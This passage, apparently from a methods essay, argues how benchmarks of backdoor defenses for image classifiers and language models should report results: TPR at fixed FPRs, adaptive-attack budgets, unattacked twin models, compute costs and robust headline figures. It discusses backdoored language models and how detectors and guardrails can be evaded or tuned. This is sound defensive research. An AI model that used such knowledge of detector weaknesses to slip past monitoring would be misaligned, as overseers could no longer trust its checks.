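A benchmark should also run each defense on some models that nobody attacked. The best comparison is the never-poisoned twin that Xu and colleagues recommend, a model trained with the same settings as the backdoored one. The benchmark should report how much accuracy the twin loses under a removal method, and the false positive rate for a detector.

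A benchmark should report the attack budget for its adaptive test. An entry might read: "Two people with the source code spent 40 hours and 200 GPU-hours on 15 attacks, and the best had an ASR of 35%." If an attack already in the suite had a higher ASR, the entry should include that result, because it means the adaptive test was too weak.

The statement should also cover the defender's information. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examines a guardrail, a filter meant to make a language model refuse harmful requests. The guardrail's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four tests or in none, depending only on which text the researchers let it read during scoring. The attack, prompts and guardrail stayed the same, and a stronger attack would not have revealed the problem.

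Readers can calculate expected alarms from the TPR, the FPR and a base rate, but many researchers do not. For *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues surveyed researchers whose papers they had reviewed, and 77% of those who replied agreed that security papers often neglect base rates.

### Earlier recommendations

Abad and colleagues make eleven recommendations. Three match items in the table: testing the defense without a backdoor, including an adaptive attacker, and repeating the runs. Three others concern the choice of tests, such as using varied datasets and attacks that are hard to see in different ways, and two concern which defenses to develop. They don't recommend reporting a TPR at a fixed FPR or a threshold set from clean data.

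Their remaining recommendations are to publish code, report execution time and agree on standard protocols. Execution time belongs with the eight items because it can determine whether a defense is usable, yet only about 5% of the papers in the survey reported it. Keenan and colleagues report that their detector took about 12 seconds per prompt on a 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a single H100 chip. At those speeds, checking a million prompts a day would occupy about 140 chips for the smaller model and 300 for the larger. Keenan and colleagues suggest using their detector to confirm alarms from one that needs less compute.

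Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, and every paper had at least three. More than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. To show the effect of such mistakes, they trained an Android malware detector on two datasets. The harmless apps in both came from Google Play, while the malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in one and Google Play in the other. The detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, so it did worse when all the apps came from Google Play. The share of malware it caught fell from 96% to 85%, but its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because ten in eleven apps were harmless.

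"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" recommends precision and recall for detection tasks, along with an AUROC restricted to tolerable false positive rates (FPRs). It gives no general rules for choosing measures because the right ones depend on the application. This is a fair objection to any fixed list. Reporting several error rates separately partly answers it, since users can weigh them as they like, but someone still has to choose the FPRs.

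In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) go further than the table by asking researchers to break results down by any feature likely to affect performance and to publish every system's result on every test case. One of their examples is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women compared with 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

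Publishing a detector's score for every input would make most of the table unnecessary, because anyone could use the scores to draw the ROC curve, find the TPR at any FPR and calculate the intervals. If each of BackdoorBench's 11,492 attack-defense pairs involved 20,000 test images, the results would fit in about a gigabyte. The obstacles to publishing them are the work of preparing the data and, as Burnell and colleagues report, researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish first. According to an analysis they cite, only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their results in full.

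Guidance from 2026 mostly covers AI evaluation in general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft standard, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* on statistical models warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may misstate their uncertainty. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network that includes nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and to check that a benchmark suits their purpose. But it excludes the two subjects on which a backdoor benchmark most needs guidance, which are adversarial testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results.

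*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in a neighbouring field, comes closer. It tests detectors that flag unfamiliar conditions while an AI system controls something, such as a simulated lunar lander. It separately reports AUROC, errors at the operating point and the delay before an alarm. It also scores each detector on undisturbed runs as if a disturbance had begun partway through. An AUROC far from 0.5 on those runs would show that the detector's scores drift over time, which could be mistaken for detection.

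### The template, filled in

Keenan and colleagues' paper is a good test of the template because it covers both images and text and has a detailed appendix. The table shows what the paper provides for the detectors that evaluate one input at a time, using CCCC for images.

| Item | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| ASR and clean accuracy | Empty (DER only) | Before the defense only |
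| Every attack, with the worst | 25 DERs, lowest 0.765 (Bpp on Tiny ImageNet) | AUROC for every backdoor, lowest 0.982 (software engineer) |
| TPR at fixed FPRs | Empty (threshold with the best DER) | Empty |
| ROC curve, logarithmic axis | Empty | Empty |
| Intervals and clean cases | 5,000 to 6,315 clean pictures per dataset, no intervals | 313 clean prompts, no intervals |
| Models without a backdoor | Empty | Empty |
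| Adaptive attack with budget | Empty | Empty (4,096 training steps against a different detector) |
| Expected alarms | Empty | Empty |

Some of the empty cells have partial substitutes. On the model trained to evade detection, the reported AUROC of 1.000 is at least 0.9995 before rounding, so the detector must have caught at least 95% of triggered prompts at an FPR of 1%. An AUROC of 0.982 does not guarantee this. The paper also tests a version of the method on a classifier without a backdoor, but only to see whether it can detect adversarial examples. It gives a significance test of CCCC's lead over STRIP (p = 0.026) instead of confidence intervals.

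The paper leaves many cells empty, but in several respects its reporting is better than most. Keenan and colleagues list every attack, explain how they chose the threshold, publish their code and report running times. They also describe errors they found in BackdoorBench's published data. From the scores they already have for clean and triggered inputs, they could calculate five of the eight rows without new experiments: the pair of ASR and accuracy, the TPRs, the ROC curves, the intervals and the expected alarms.

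The number of prompts would still limit the language-model results. With 313 clean prompts, an FPR of 1% means about three false alarms, and an FPR of 0.1% is too low to measure. Only the rows on unattacked models and adaptive attacks need new experiments. The adaptive attacks would be harder to run because the detector is so slow.

### Would anyone read it, and who would pay?

Burnell and colleagues accept that aggregate scores are useful at a glance and that detailed results take up space. A table with a row for every attack can still be useful, even though few people will read it. For example, someone choosing between CCCC and STRIP can check the appendix to Keenan and colleagues' paper to see which attacks each handles better. A leaderboard can show one line per defense and put the results for each attack in a downloadable file.

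Reporting more detail also creates more chances for misleading results. If researchers split a test into 50 groups, some will look bad by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the groups in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons. Choosing groups in advance is easier for backdoor benchmarks than for most others, because the attacks are natural groups and the organisers choose them before the test.

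Developers will also tune their defenses to whatever a leaderboard measures. ISED warn that rigid reporting rules may encourage this. Reporting TPR at two FPRs makes it harder to score well by tuning for a single FPR, but developers can still tune a defense to the attacks in the suite. The usual protection is to keep some attacks secret, as the TrojAI testers did with their models. That conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' request to publish the details of every test case. One compromise is to publish all the scores immediately and release the hidden attacks only after the organisers have replaced them.

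The most serious objection is the amount of computing required. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. With preparation and failed runs, the project used up a full year's allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Many university groups don't have the computing for such a survey, and NAAIMES call it an open question whether versions of evaluations that need less computing count as good practice.

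A group with one new defense needs far fewer runs. Ten attacks with three training runs each, plus three unattacked models, come to 33 runs, or about two days of computing at Abad and colleagues' average time per run. Running all the rival defenses takes more computing, so Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results that would save each group from repeating those runs.

Organisers can also run the tests themselves, as NIST did for TrojAI. Reese and colleagues write that the programme published its datasets and leaderboard partly to involve outside researchers. They report that researchers around the world used the data, but that the programme engaged with them less than it had hoped.

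Each defense needs its own adaptive attack, so groups can't share that work in the same way. A small group should be able to write "not tested" in the adaptive attack row. This takes no effort, and it gives readers information that they now have to discover for themselves when reading most papers.

People may leave voluntary templates empty even when filling them in takes little effort. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 published AI results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. Outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of those details, and developers supplied none, for the 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported. A benchmark's own software should therefore fill in as many rows as it can.

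### A different headline number

A leaderboard still needs an order. One candidate for detectors is a low quantile, over attacks, of the TPR at a fixed FPR. Suppose three detectors each face the same ten attacks, with every threshold set for an FPR of 1%. These are their invented TPRs, in percent, from highest to lowest:

- Detector A: 99, 99, 98, 98, 97, 97, 96, 95, 40, 5
- Detector B: 90, 89, 88, 86, 85, 84, 82, 80, 78, 10
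- Detector C: 75, 74, 73, 72, 70, 70, 68, 66, 64, 60

| Detector | Average | Second-lowest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **82.4%** | 40% | 5% |
| B | 77.2% | **78%** | 10% |
| C | 69.2% | 64% | **60%** |

Each column has a different winner. A is best on average because it catches nearly everything from eight attacks, but it does badly on the other two. C is best against an attacker who can use any of the ten. B has the highest second-lowest TPR, but it is the right choice only for a user who can rule out the one attack it misses.

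The second-lowest result is also less noisy than the lowest. If a detector's true TPR were 80% against all ten attacks and testers used 500 triggered inputs for each, the lowest measured TPR would average about 77.2% and the second-lowest about 78.2%. Chance differences between training runs would lower both averages further, but one unlucky model would still affect the second-lowest result less.

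Anyone who controls the suite can inflate this figure. If the organisers added ten easy attacks that every detector caught 99% of the time, the equivalent figure would be the fourth-lowest TPR of 20. A would rise from 40% to 96%, B from 78% to 82% and C from 64% to 68%, so the detectors would again rank in the order of their averages. The lowest TPRs would not change. The organisers therefore have to fix the suite in advance and count near-duplicate attacks as one.

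A developer can also ignore one attack in ten without affecting the headline number, as B's developer may have done. The lowest TPR should therefore always appear beside the headline number, with the name of the attack. Removal methods need a different headline number, such as the second-highest ASR for defenses that keep accuracy loss within a fixed limit.

None of these figures measures performance against an attacker who has studied the defense, so a benchmark should report the adaptive-attack result on the same line. If B did worst against WaNet, its entry would read: "78% at 1% FPR; worst attack WaNet, 10%; adaptive attack not tested."
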